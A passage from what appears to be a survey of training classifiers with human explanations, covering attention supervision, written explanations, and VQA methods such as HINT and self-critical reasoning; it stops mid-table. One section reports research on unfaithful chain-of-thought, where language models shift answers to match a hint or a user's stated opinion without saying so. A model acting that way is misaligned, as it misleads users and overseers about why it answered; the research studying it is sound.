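Ferreira and colleagues conclude that stronger reliance on the marked words does not seem to cause the gains. The gains appeared when reliance had hardly changed, and accuracy fell when reliance had changed more. Among individual models, neither F1 nor agreement with the rationales on SST predicted which would do well on OOD data, and neither did agreement measured on the OOD reviews. A developer therefore could not use plausibility to pick the most robust of several trained models.

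There may be little gain to explain. The largest improvement from guided attention was 2.1 points, on the long film reviews, where the ordinary classifier's standard deviation was 4.4. Of the four out-of-distribution improvements, only the 0.7-point gain on Yelp is significant at the 5% level under Welch's t-test, and it would not remain significant after correction for four tests. Much of the average gain came from having fewer very poor runs. Joshi and colleagues reported a gain of 5.7 points on long film reviews, but the gain here was 0.1 with the same attribution technique, loss and pretrained model.

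The study covers one task, sentiment, and one pretrained model of the smaller "base" size. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that other tasks would behave differently, but few datasets have the highlights needed to check. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* covers six datasets and four models of 110 to 160 million parameters. Attention supervision helped its BERT model on unfamiliar topics, but the results varied by task and model. This is consistent with a small and unreliable gain, though the experiments measured accuracy rather than which words the models relied on.

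Poor rationales may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy under the constraint. Carton and colleagues had rated the SST rationales as poor, so forcing a classifier to rely almost entirely on them would likely lower its accuracy. The stronger rationales of FEVER or MultiRC might lower it less. The bound was also extreme, because it pushed the classifier to rely on the marked words as much as possible. A classifier that relied on them only somewhat more might keep its accuracy, and Ferreira and colleagues leave open how much reliance is desirable.

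### Where the argument breaks down

The usual case for explanation supervision runs from better attributions to better reasons. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Training makes the guided attribution agree better with the human rationale.
2. In an ordinary classifier, that attribution technique gives a fair estimate of what the output depends on.
3. The estimate stays fair after training has pushed it towards the rationale. **This premise fails for top-layer attention.**
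4. The words in the rationale are good reasons for the label.

If all four held, the supervised classifier would have better reasons for its labels. Any explanation technique becomes less trustworthy once a model is trained to make it produce a particular result, because training lowers the loss in whatever way is easiest. With top-layer attention, the easiest way is to rearrange the last layer. Rollout has no similarly easy solution, so the constraint changed the whole network.

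Researchers already disagreed about whether attention gives a fair estimate of which words matter, even in an ordinary classifier. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the attention of recurrent networks correlated only weakly with gradients, and that very different attention weights often produced nearly the same output. In one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, independently of the network that computes them, and that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. They also passed trained attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. Its F1 on IMDb reviews was 0.905 with those weights and 0.863 with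 equal weights, so the attention did carry information about which words matter. In their view, the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network to give the same outputs as an ordinary one while making its attention as different as possible from the original's. On IMDb the attention changed substantially, yet F1 was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Attention supervision works in much the same way, except that it moves attention towards the words people marked, so it is not surprising that it can leave the classifier's decisions almost unchanged.

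### Can sturdier attributions close the gap?

A possible reply is that the attributions are at fault, and that a technique harder to satisfy superficially would give better results. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) pursue this in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* for features that a model should ignore. The original penalty of Ross and colleagues makes the gradient for those features small only at the exact training examples. The gradient may be large for slightly different inputs, so the model can still be sensitive to those features.

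Their method, R4, penalises the largest gradient anywhere nearby:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m is 1 for features to ignore and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The maximum is over all changes ξ up to a chosen size, and m limits those changes to the features to ignore. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the method approximates it.

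A word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so for text the method swaps words on the list of known shortcuts for others on the list. One version makes random swaps and keeps the largest gradients. The other goes through the listed words in a review one at a time and picks the replacement with the largest gradient.

Ghitu and colleagues tested this with BERT on IMDb reviews. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two names at random into each test review. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group of test reviews it classifies least accurately.

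| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Penalty at the training text | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Penalty averaged over random swaps of any words | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| R4, random swaps of listed words | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| R4, search for the worst swaps | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

The classifier trained on labels alone evidently just followed the planted name. R4 removed most of that dependence. The names are random in the test reviews, so a classifier that uses them makes mistakes, and the dependence can be seen directly from those mistakes without an attribution technique.

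This answers only part of Ferreira and colleagues' objection. The experiment shows that a more robust penalty can stop a classifier from using listed words, but not that marking "dull" makes a classifier use it. Ghitu and colleagues also acknowledge that suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

They also found that weight decay, a standard term that keeps all parameters small, was a confounder in their image experiments. On handwritten digits with a planted patch, the accuracy of most methods depended heavily on weight decay and hardly at all on how many images had annotations. Some gains that earlier studies credited to explanations may therefore have come from weight decay.

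*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the explanation to match the model. A language model learns to state which pieces of the supplied information its answer used. To get training labels, the method removes pieces of information and checks whether the answer depends on them. It uses these labels to rewrite only the final statement about what was used. A statement counts as wrong if it omits information the answer depended on or cites information it didn't need. This training could make the model's account of what it used more faithful, but it isn't meant to improve the reasons behind its answers.

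### What should a new study check?

A study that claims better reasons, and not just better-looking attributions, could run these checks:

- Compute attributions with techniques outside the training loss, including a global one that does well in removal tests. Compare any change with the normal variation between seeds.
- Delete the marked words from the test texts, then delete the same number of unmarked words instead. Compared with an ordinary classifier, one that relies more on the rationale should react more to the first deletion and less to the second. Sufficiency alone is a weak test, since *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found that good sufficiency scores did not predict which rationales would improve classification.
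- Plant a shortcut and randomise it in the test data, which shows directly whether the classifier uses it.
- Report the explanation loss beside the lowest value it reaches when trained alone. Without this, a lack of effect could simply mean that training left the loss high, as it did with rollout.
- Repeat the training with random tokens in place of the rationales. *Disagreeing Rationales* did this for attention supervision on the Portuguese comments of HateBRXplain. Agreement with the human marks fell from 0.716 to 0.373, but accuracy was 0.904 both times. The experiment used a single seed, so it cannot rule out a small difference.
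- Use many seeds. With Ferreira and colleagues' standard deviation of 4.4 points on long film reviews, the average of three runs has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is more than the whole gain they measured there.
- Tune weight decay as carefully for the ordinary classifier as for the supervised one, and choose all settings without looking at the OOD test data.

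## What can be taught with explanations written in sentences?

Highlighting "husband" shows that the word matters but not whose husband is meant. A free-text explanation can state whose husband he is, add missing knowledge, or give a rule that applies to many texts.

Relations, rules and background knowledge are all useful for finding married couples in news articles. The classifier takes a sentence that contains two names and predicts whether it suggests that the two people are married. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for this task in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*. One explanation gives a relation, that "her husband" is within three words of the second person. Another gives a rule, that the answer is no if the sentence contains none of the words "married", "spouse", "husband" and "wife". Murty, Koh and Liang (2020), in *ExpBERT*,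 give an example of background knowledge, that married couples typically go on honeymoons.

Hartmann and Sonntag suspect that writing explanations takes longer than highlighting, but they found no study that compares the two. Hancock and colleagues collected 30 explanations in about the time it took to collect 60 labels, so each explanation took about twice as long as a label. Zaidan and colleagues measured roughly the same ratio for highlights.

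### Turning sentences into rules and features

Hancock and colleagues used explanations to label more training data, in four steps.

1. A parser with 200 grammar templates translates each explanation into candidate rules. A rule is a small program that labels a sentence positive or negative, or abstains.
2. Filters discard bad candidates. The parser may read "right before" as "immediately before" or as "to the right of", and the second reading would mislabel the very sentence that the annotator was explaining. Other filters remove duplicates and rules that give every sentence the same label.
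3. The remaining rules label thousands of new sentences. Where they disagree, a statistical model gives more weight to rules that conflict less with the others.
4. An ordinary classifier trains on these labels.

In the married-couples task, 30 explanations produced 156 candidate rules, of which only 10% were correct translations. The filters kept 19 rules, and 84% of those were correct. The table compares the F1 scores of classifiers trained with 30 explanations to those of classifiers trained with ordinary labels.

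| Task | F1 with 30 explanations | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Are these two people married? | 50.1 | 41.8 with 3,000 labels, 55.0 with 10,000 |
| Does this chemical cause this disease? | 42.3 | 41.9 with 1,000 labels, 44.5 with 3,000 |
| Does this enzyme act on this protein? | 47.3 | 46.8 with 150 labels, 51.0 with 300 |

Hancock and colleagues report that each explanation replaced 5 to 100 labels on average. Since an explanation takes about twice as long to write as a label, the saving in annotation time is about half that factor. The method also needs plenty of unlabelled text, over 22,000 examples for the task about married couples. The researchers designed the grammar after studying 500 other explanations for that task, so the method might not do as well at first on a new task. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) describes another method based on parsing, in which one extra explanation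 helped about as much as 13 to 30 labelled examples.

Translating the explanations accurately mattered little. Replacing the parser's output with perfect handmade translations raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8. People's rules are often not very good when taken literally. One annotator wrote that a couple was married because "husband" came right before the first person's name. That rule had an accuracy of 13.6%, and changing "first" to "second" raised it to 66.2%.

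A parser of this kind can't handle a statement about honeymoons. ExpBERT has a language model interpret the explanations instead. It uses a BERT model already trained on MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For an input x and explanations e₁ to eₙ, it computes

v(x) = [I(x, e₁), …, I(x, eₙ)]

where I(x, e) is the vector that BERT produces when it reads the input and the explanation together. If a news sentence describes Anna and Ben's honeymoon, the vector for "Anna and Ben went on a honeymoon" should reflect that this statement follows. A small classifier then learns from all these vectors which relation holds. The same explanations serve for every input, so nobody has to explain individual examples.

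Adding 40 explanations, which took about a minute each to write, raised a classifier's F1 on identifying married couples from 52.9 to 63.5. With the explanations, the classifier needed about 2,000 labelled examples to match one trained on 22,000 without them. Murty and colleagues call this a 20-fold reduction, although those rounded figures give a factor of 11. On TACRED, a dataset with 41 kinds of relation, 128 explanations reduced the labels needed by a factor of three.

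Part of the gain did not depend on the content of the explanations. When Murty and colleagues replaced the words in them with random ones, F1 on the married-couples task was 56.4, so random words produced a third of the improvement. On the disease task, real explanations raised F1 from 49.7 to 52.4, and random words did not help.

Written rules can also correct a trained classifier. Yao and colleagues did this in 2021 with compositional explanations, which combine several conditions about particular words. A person might write that "Nolan" should count less when it comes directly before "film". Hartmann and Sonntag cite the method as a way to adapt a model to a new domain.

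### Writing the explanation before or after the label

A model can also learn to write explanations itself, either before or after the label. Only an explanation written before the label can influence it.

Camburu and colleagues tried both orders on e-SNLI in 2018, with recurrent networks. In the explanation-first version, one network wrote an explanation and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone. The accuracies are averages over five seeds. The researchers judged the explanations for 100 test pairs by hand, and for the label-first model they counted only the pairs it had labelled correctly.

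| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Correct explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0 | – |
| Label first | 84.0 | 34.7 |
| Explanation first | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7 | 64.3 |

Writing the label before the explanation did not change accuracy. Writing the explanation first lowered it by about 2.3 points but produced much better explanations. Some of that improvement may come from model selection, since the researchers chose the label-first model for its label accuracy and the others for their explanations.

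Camburu and colleagues argue that a right label from an explanation-first model deserves more trust because it is more likely to rest on the right reasons. This argument is only partly convincing. In the version with attention, the second network chose the right label far more often than the first network wrote a correct explanation, so some right labels must have come from wrong or incomplete explanations. The wording of an e-SNLI explanation also often reveals the label. A network given only the human explanations chose the right label 96.8% of the time.

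In another of their experiments, a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair guessed 66 of 100 labels correctly, but a similar network wrote correct explanations for only about seven. The shortcut therefore helps much less with writing explanations than with predicting labels, which suggests that training on explanations might discourage shortcuts.

### Resisting planted shortcuts

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They selected 1,000 training examples in which a meaningless cue perfectly predicted the label. With the length cue, for example, every offensive post was longer than the median and no inoffensive post was. The other main cues were a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters of similar texts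 formed by a program. In the 500 test examples, the cue no longer predicted the label.

One copy of GPT-3 was trained to write only the label, and another to write an explanation and then the label, using human explanations as examples. The table shows accuracy after training without a planted cue, then average accuracy after training with one.

| Task | Labels only (%) | With explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
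| ComVE: which of two sentences makes sense? | 97.0 → 91.9 | 95.6 → 91.7 |
| CREAK: is this claim true? | 84.2 → 69.1 | 85.0 → 79.1 |
| e-SNLI: does one sentence follow from the other? | 91.6 → 71.4 | 89.2 → 84.4 |
| SBIC: is this post offensive? | 79.0 → 67.9 | 75.0 → 70.4 |

Explanations reduced the drop from 15.1 points to 6.0 on CREAK and from 20.3 to 4.9 on e-SNLI. These gains are too large to come from the choice of test examples, which adds an uncertainty of about two points to each result. On ComVE, the drop was smaller with explanations only because the starting point was lower. Explanations also did little against the length cue in the offensive posts, where accuracy was 50.4% without them and 53.4% with them. Guessing would give 50%.

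Ludan and colleagues also weakened the correlation between the cluster cue and the e-SNLI labels, and found that explanations helped only when it was above about 0.8. Many natural shortcuts, such as the word "never" in MNLI, are weaker than that.

As a control, Ludan and colleagues gave each training example an explanation written for another example with the same label. Averaged over CREAK and e-SNLI and three of the cues, real explanations raised accuracy by 10.25 points and the irrelevant ones by 2.85, so the content of the explanations accounted for most of the gain. They suspect that even an irrelevant explanation distracts the model from the cue.

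Results on naturally occurring shortcuts are less favourable. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* tested models of 140 to 774 million parameters, far smaller than GPT-3. On sentence pairs, writing explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when training data were scarce, but tended to make them less robust with more data. T5 models that wrote explanations did worse at every training size on HANS, which tests whether models guess from sentence structure. On commonsense questions, the effect varied with the model and the amount of data.

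The two studies may not conflict. Ludan and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples, and most of the improvements in the other study also came with small training sets. Their model wrote the explanation before the label, while the models in the other study wrote the label first. Larger models benefited more in both studies.

### Learning from explanations that a model wrote

Language models can also write the training explanations. In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues used a form of distillation in which they trained small models on reasons written by a much larger one. The larger model might pass on knowledge that the small ones lack.

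Ludan and colleagues' results suggest that explanations can help without adding new knowledge. They gave GPT-3 ten training examples with human explanations and had it explain the rest, given the correct labels. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on these explanations raised average accuracy under the planted cues by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. Apart from the labels, GPT-3's explanations could hardly contain information it didn't already have, so the benefit probably came from training it to reach the answer in a more useful way.

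Explanations may help small models less. When there was a planted cue, human explanations raised the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, by only 1.8 points on average, compared with 6.9 for the largest. Without a cue, they lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 13.2 points. Ludan and colleagues think that it struggled to write good explanations. When a model writes its explanation before choosing a label, a poor explanation can affect the label. Training the model to write explanations as a separate task would avoid this, because it could give a label without writing an explanation.

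### When can an explanation help?

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, offer a more general account. They write learning as a search for the model parameters θ that are most probable given the inputs X and outputs Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ ∫ p(Y | X, Z, θ) p(Z | X) p(θ) dZ

Z stands for extra information, such as an explanation found in a database. An explanation can enter this formula in three places. It can be part of the target Y, when the model learns to write it, or part of the input, X or Z, as in ExpBERT. It can also shape the prior p(θ), which favours some models over others, as penalties on attributions do.

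Hase and Bansal prefer inputs, partly because none of the four earlier studies they cite on written explanations as targets had improved accuracy. But new texts arrive without explanations. Their model therefore looks up explanations that people wrote for other training examples, and computes

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) × p(e | x)

where the sum covers the retrieved explanations e. The factor p(e | x) measures how well an explanation matches the input, and p(y | x, e) is the label's probability given both.

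They tested this on an artificial task in which they controlled how useful an explanation was. Each example is a sequence of 20 integers, such as one that starts with

962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, 99, …

The sequence starts with 962, an index that links it to its explanation, (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The sequence's second number is 1, which means the model has to use the first pair in the explanation and check whether the sequence has more 80s than 40s. It has two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1. If the second number had been 2, the model would have had to compare 17s with 27s. The index is like the topic of a question, and the explanation is like the background knowledge needed to answer it.

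The training set had 5,000 sequences with 500 different indices. RoBERTa reached about 62% accuracy without explanations and over 98% with retrieved explanations. Training on 50,000 sequences without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%. With just a few indices, however, RoBERTa learned from the labels alone which integers to compare.

From variations of this task, Hase and Bansal derived six conditions for success:

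1. The explanation provides useful information that the model cannot infer as easily from the input alone.
2. Some easily computed feature links new inputs to the right explanations. Without the index, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
3. Explanations of some examples are relevant to others.
4. The model can learn to interpret the explanations.
5. The classifier is already reasonably good before the retrieval model starts to learn.
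6. The retrieval model is reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn.

The fourth condition matters most for shortcuts. In one variation, the two pairs of integers always agreed in training, so comparing the wrong pair worked as well as comparing the right one. Explanations that named only the right pair, which were just two more integers to RoBERTa, did not make it use that pair. Accuracy stayed around 75% on test data, where the pairs could disagree. GPT-3 had learned a great deal of language before Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned it, which may be why explanations helped it against a perfect shortcut.

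Hase and Bansal found that retrieving explanations brought no significant gain on real data. With the full e-SNLI training set, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them. With 10,000 TACRED examples, it was 85.5% without explanations and 86.1% with them. Doubling the TACRED labels from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 points without explanations. Hase and Bansal could not tell which of the six conditions had failed.

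ExpBERT had improved F1 on TACRED by 3.2 points. The results may differ because Murty and colleagues kept BERT's parameters fixed, whereas Hase and Bansal trained all of RoBERTa on the task. A model that can adapt fully may learn from the labels much of the information that the explanations would have provided.

### Does a written explanation reflect the model's decision?

Written explanations, too, can be plausible but unfaithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) reviews earlier tests of this. In 2019, researchers got models to write contradictory explanations by making an inconsequential change to the input. Work from 2023 showed that large language models interpret evidence selectively to reach an answer that seems fixed in advance.

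Another test is simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will answer when the input changes. Hase and Potts turned this test into a training method for chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They added a hint to each two-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The hints used in training changed the answers of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 35% of general-knowledge questions.

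A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the reasoning counts as unfaithful, and the first model rewrites it until the simulator predicts correctly, with at most ten attempts. Training then minimises

loss = −R log p(faithful) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(unfaithful))

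where each p is the probability that the model gives to that reasoning and its answer, and R is a weight that depends on how much the reasoning helped or misled the simulator.

On SNLI sentence pairs, the simulator detected 87% of hint-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. On general-knowledge questions, the large model Qwen3-235B scored 25 points higher after training than with the best prompt instructing it to give faithful reasoning. This score combines detections and false alarms. Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

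Like the training in *Did the Model Use That?*, this method targets the model's explanation of its decision, not the decision itself. In one test question, a woman asked whether it was unacceptable to have eaten her husband's last donut, and the prompt added that the user thought the answer was no. Without that hint, gpt-oss-120b answered yes. With it, the model answered no both before and after training, but only the trained model wrote that it was adjusting its answer to match the user's opinion.

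The gains were much smaller, only about two points of accuracy, when the simulator had to predict answers to related questions instead of the effect of a hint. On two of four datasets, the gain came because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning was more informative. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the two kinds of test. For Qwen3-235B, the combined measure rose only from 53% to 57% with hints against an answer, compared with 34% to 72% with hints in favour of one.

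## How are visual question answering systems taught where to look?

Researchers have trained VQA systems on human attention maps, on image regions that a program matched to questions, and on written explanations. Some used this data to supervise the system's attention, but accuracy hardly changed. Others used it to control how strongly each answer depends on each region, and reported gains of seven to ten points on a test where guessing from the question lowers the score.

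### Answering without the image

A VQA system can often answer "What colour is the banana?" correctly from the question alone. In *VQA* (2015), which introduced the first version of the VQA dataset, an answer gets full credit if at least three of ten people gave it. A network that received only the question scored 50.4%, and the same kind of network scored 57.8% when it also received the image. People who had to guess without the image scored only 41%, so the network had presumably learned which answers are common in the dataset.

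Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured some of these regularities in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting with "How many". Answering "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, because people wrote the questions while viewing the images and mostly asked about things that were there.

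To weaken this shortcut, Goyal and colleagues built a second version, VQA v2. They showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 similar images, and asked them to pick one that would change the answer. A system that ignores the image must answer wrongly for at least one of the two images. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image, for example because hardly any photograph showed a banana that wasn't yellow. A question-only network still scored 43.0% on VQA v2.

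### VQA-CP

In VQA v2, an answer that is common in training is also common in testing, so guessing it still improves a model's score. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage with VQA-CP ("visual question answering under changing priors"). They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped them by their first few words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but in different groups if one answer is "white" and the other is "black". They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set.

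The most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in testing. The kinds of images stay the same, and 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training questions. A system that bases its answers on the image should therefore do about equally well on both datasets. Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested several existing systems on each.

| System | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP (%) |
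|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each question type | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Network that receives only the question | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 59.7 | 36.3 |

According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), VQA-CP had become the standard out-of-distribution benchmark for VQA. It probably helped that VQA-CP reuses a familiar dataset and targets the shortcut that most worried researchers. The same paper identifies two serious weaknesses. Answers that are common in training tend to be rare in testing and vice versa, so a method can improve its score just by avoiding the common training answers. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, and most researchers chose their settings on the test set, which inflates the reported accuracy.

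### Supervising attention directly

The base model in most of these experiments is UpDn, short for "bottom-up top-down attention". An object detector picks out regions of the image, typically 36, and represents each as a vector. UpDn then gives each region an attention weight that depends on the question and takes the weighted average of the vectors. The final layers combine this average with the question's vector and score the possible answers. Other attention-based systems work similarly, though many use a grid of image cells instead of detected objects.

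The most direct way to supervise a visual question answering system's attention is to train its attention weights to resemble human attention maps. The VQA-HAT maps, which people made by sharpening blurred images, cover only about a tenth of the questions in the first VQA dataset. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (Qiao, Dong and Xu, 2017) therefore trained a network on these maps and used it to generate maps for all of VQA v2. In a test on VQA-HAT, the generated maps had a rank correlation of 0.668 with human maps, higher than the 0.623 between the maps of different people. The generated maps can score higher because the network learns what many people's maps have in common.

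Qiao and colleagues then added the squared difference between the model's attention and the generated map to the training loss of MLB, an attention-based model from 2016. Accuracy on VQA v2 rose from 61.84% to 61.99%. They concluded that human-like attention helps, but they didn't report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so the 0.15-point gain could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues used the regions that their program had matched to questions in Visual Genome. Their loss is

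total loss = cross-entropy + α(t) × KL(matched regions, attention)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The weight α(t) = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)) falls from 1 at the start of training to 0 at step T. The matched regions are partly subjective, so the loss guides attention early on and later lets the system depart from them. The table shows the change for three models, with one extra run in which α stayed at 1.

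| Model | Accuracy on VQA v2 (%) | Correlation with VQA-HAT maps |
|---|---|---|
| MCB | 62.27 → 62.24 | 0.276 → 0.517 |
| MCB, α fixed at 1 | 62.27 → 60.51 | 0.276 → 0.580 |
| MFB | 65.22 → 65.36 | 0.276 → 0.416 |
| MFH | 66.17 → 66.31 | 0.354 → 0.483 |

Attention became much more human-like while accuracy barely moved. The run with the most human-like attention had the lowest accuracy.

Neither study used VQA-CP. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried attention supervision on that dataset with UpDn, and accuracy was 39.4% with it and 39.5% without. Their explanation is that the layers after the attention can still produce an answer without using the image. To check this, they ranked image regions by how much masking each one changed the score of the predicted answer. This ranking correlated at only 0.10 with the attention weights, but at 0.48 with gradients. Ferreira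 and colleagues later found a very similar problem in text classifiers.

Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors*, trained a network to match phrases in the question to image regions, without human attention maps. They blended its weights with the system's own attention, both in training and when answering new questions. This raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.3% to 64.3%. Random weights gave 63.6% and equal weights 63.7%, so at least a third of the gain did not depend on finding the right regions. The benefit was larger with few labels. With only 10% of the training data, a stronger model called BAN improved from 50.1% to 54.2%.

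### HINT

Selvaraju and colleagues' method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), supervises gradients instead of attention. It compares a person's ranking of the image regions with the model's.

1. Each region gets a human score, inside / (inside + outside), where the two terms are the average values of the human map inside and outside the region. If the map averages 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside, the score is 0.75.
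2. The model's sensitivity to a region is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's vector, added up over all the numbers in the vector.
3. For every pair of regions that the model orders differently from the person, the loss increases by the absolute difference between the two sensitivities.

The full objective is

total loss = Σ |difference in sensitivity| + λ × prediction loss

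where the sum covers the misordered pairs and λ is 10 for VQA. Suppose a person ranks region A above B and B above C, while the model's sensitivities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Pair | Model's sensitivities | Order | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 and 0.5 | Wrong | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.1 and 0.2 | Wrong | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.5 and 0.2 | Right | 0 |

Two of the three pairs are in the wrong order, and the ranking loss is 0.5. While they stay that way, the loss equals B + C − 2A, so training raises the sensitivity to A twice as strongly as it lowers each of the others. Once the order is right, for instance with sensitivities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is zero. Because only the order matters, the human scores and the sensitivities don't need a common scale, which avoids the mismatch between human marks and attributions that affects other explanation losses.

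The sensitivities depend on every layer from the attention to the final classification, so the loss can change all of these layers. However, training requires the gradient of a gradient, as it does with the gradient penalties for text.

Selvaraju and colleagues first trained UpDn normally, then fine-tuned it with human maps for about 6% of the data. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose 7.2 points, from 39.5% to 46.7%. With maps for only 1.5% of the data, it still rose by about 5 points. The paper's introduction gives the improvement over the best earlier method as 8 points, but its results table shows 5.6.

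HINT also raised the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human maps on new images from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still weak. In one example, UpDn answered "red" to the question "What color are the signs?" After HINT, it answered "red and white", and the influential regions included both a red stop sign and a white street sign.

### Self-critical reasoning

HINT uses only the correct answer's sensitivities, but a wrong answer can depend on the same region. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives the example of an image of a man eating a banana. When asked what the man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", which was a much more common answer in training than "banana", even though the region that most influenced this answer showed the banana. For 35.5% of the VQA-CP test questions, UpDn gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive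 to the key region than the right answer was.

Self-critical reasoning (SCR) starts with six candidate regions for each question and adds two losses. The first compares how sensitive the correct answer is to a candidate and to each non-candidate region, and penalises any non-candidate region that has more influence. The candidate with the smallest total penalty becomes the key region. This does not require a complete ranking of regions, so it also works with explanations that only name some objects.

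The second loss covers up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one:

self-critical loss = Σ w(a) × [S(a, k) − S(correct, k)]

Here S(a, k) is the sensitivity of wrong answer a to the key region k. The weight w(a) increases with the difference in meaning between a and the correct answer, so "cattle" gets a small weight when the correct answer is "cow". Suppose the wrong answer "hot dog" has a sensitivity of 0.6 to the banana region, the correct answer "banana" has 0.4, and the weight is 0.5. The loss is then 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. Training can reduce it by making "hot dog" depend less on that region or "banana" depend more on it.

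With candidate regions from human maps, SCR raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.2%, averaged over three runs. Most of the gain came from the first loss. In the version that used written explanations, the first loss alone raised accuracy to 47.8%, and adding the self-critical loss raised it to 49.5%. The share of wrong answers that were too sensitive to the key region fell from 35.5% to about 20%.

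### Using written explanations

Wu and Mooney took the nouns from the written reasons in VQA-X and looked for detected objects with similar names. They used the six best matches as the candidate regions. This worked slightly better than using the human maps, with only about half as many explanations.

One version of SCR needs no human explanations and uses the nouns from the question and its correct answer instead. It reached 48.5%, so the human explanations account for at most about one point of SCR's ten-point gain, even though the automatic candidates included only 54% to 57% of the objects found with human help.

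Reducing an explanation to its nouns also discards its information about attributes, relations and background knowledge. *Improving VQA and its Explanations by Comparing Competing Explanations* (Wu, Chen and Mooney, 2020) uses the whole sentence, in four steps.

1. The base system picks its ten highest-scoring answers.
2. For each answer, the method retrieves eight human explanations from training questions that had the same answer, choosing those with the most similar questions and images.
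3. A second network, the verifier, scores how well each explanation supports the answer, given the question and the image. In training, it learns to give a high score to the matching human explanation and a low score when the question, image, answer or explanation is replaced.
4. Each answer's original score is multiplied by its best verification score.

In one example, the question "Is this in an Asian country?" accompanies a picture of a train. The base system scores each answer separately, giving "no" 0.88 and "yes" 0.79. The explanations retrieved for "no" include "The wording on the train is in English", and their best verification score is 0.17. Those for "yes" include "The signs are all in Japanese", and their best verification score is 0.97. The final scores are 0.15 for "no" and 0.77 for "yes", the correct answer.

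Wu and colleagues tested this on VQA-X, whose questions are harder than average, but not on VQA-CP. UpDn's accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.7%. Accuracy was still 77.8% when the verification scores were left out at the end, so most of the gain came from training on the explanations. Training only the verifier, with UpDn kept fixed, raised accuracy to just 75.3%.

The gains were smaller for stronger systems, as with highlighted words in text. UpDn trained on all of VQA v2 improved from 83.6% to 85.4%. LXMERT, a transformer, improved from 76.8% to 78.0% when trained on VQA-X alone and from 83.7% to 84.7% with VQA v2. The test set had 3,427 questions, so one point is only about 34 questions.

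### The gains claimed at the time

The table compares UpDn's reported accuracy before and after each kind of supervision. Each study trained separate copies of the model for VQA-CP and VQA v2.

| Supervision | VQA-CP (%) | VQA v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
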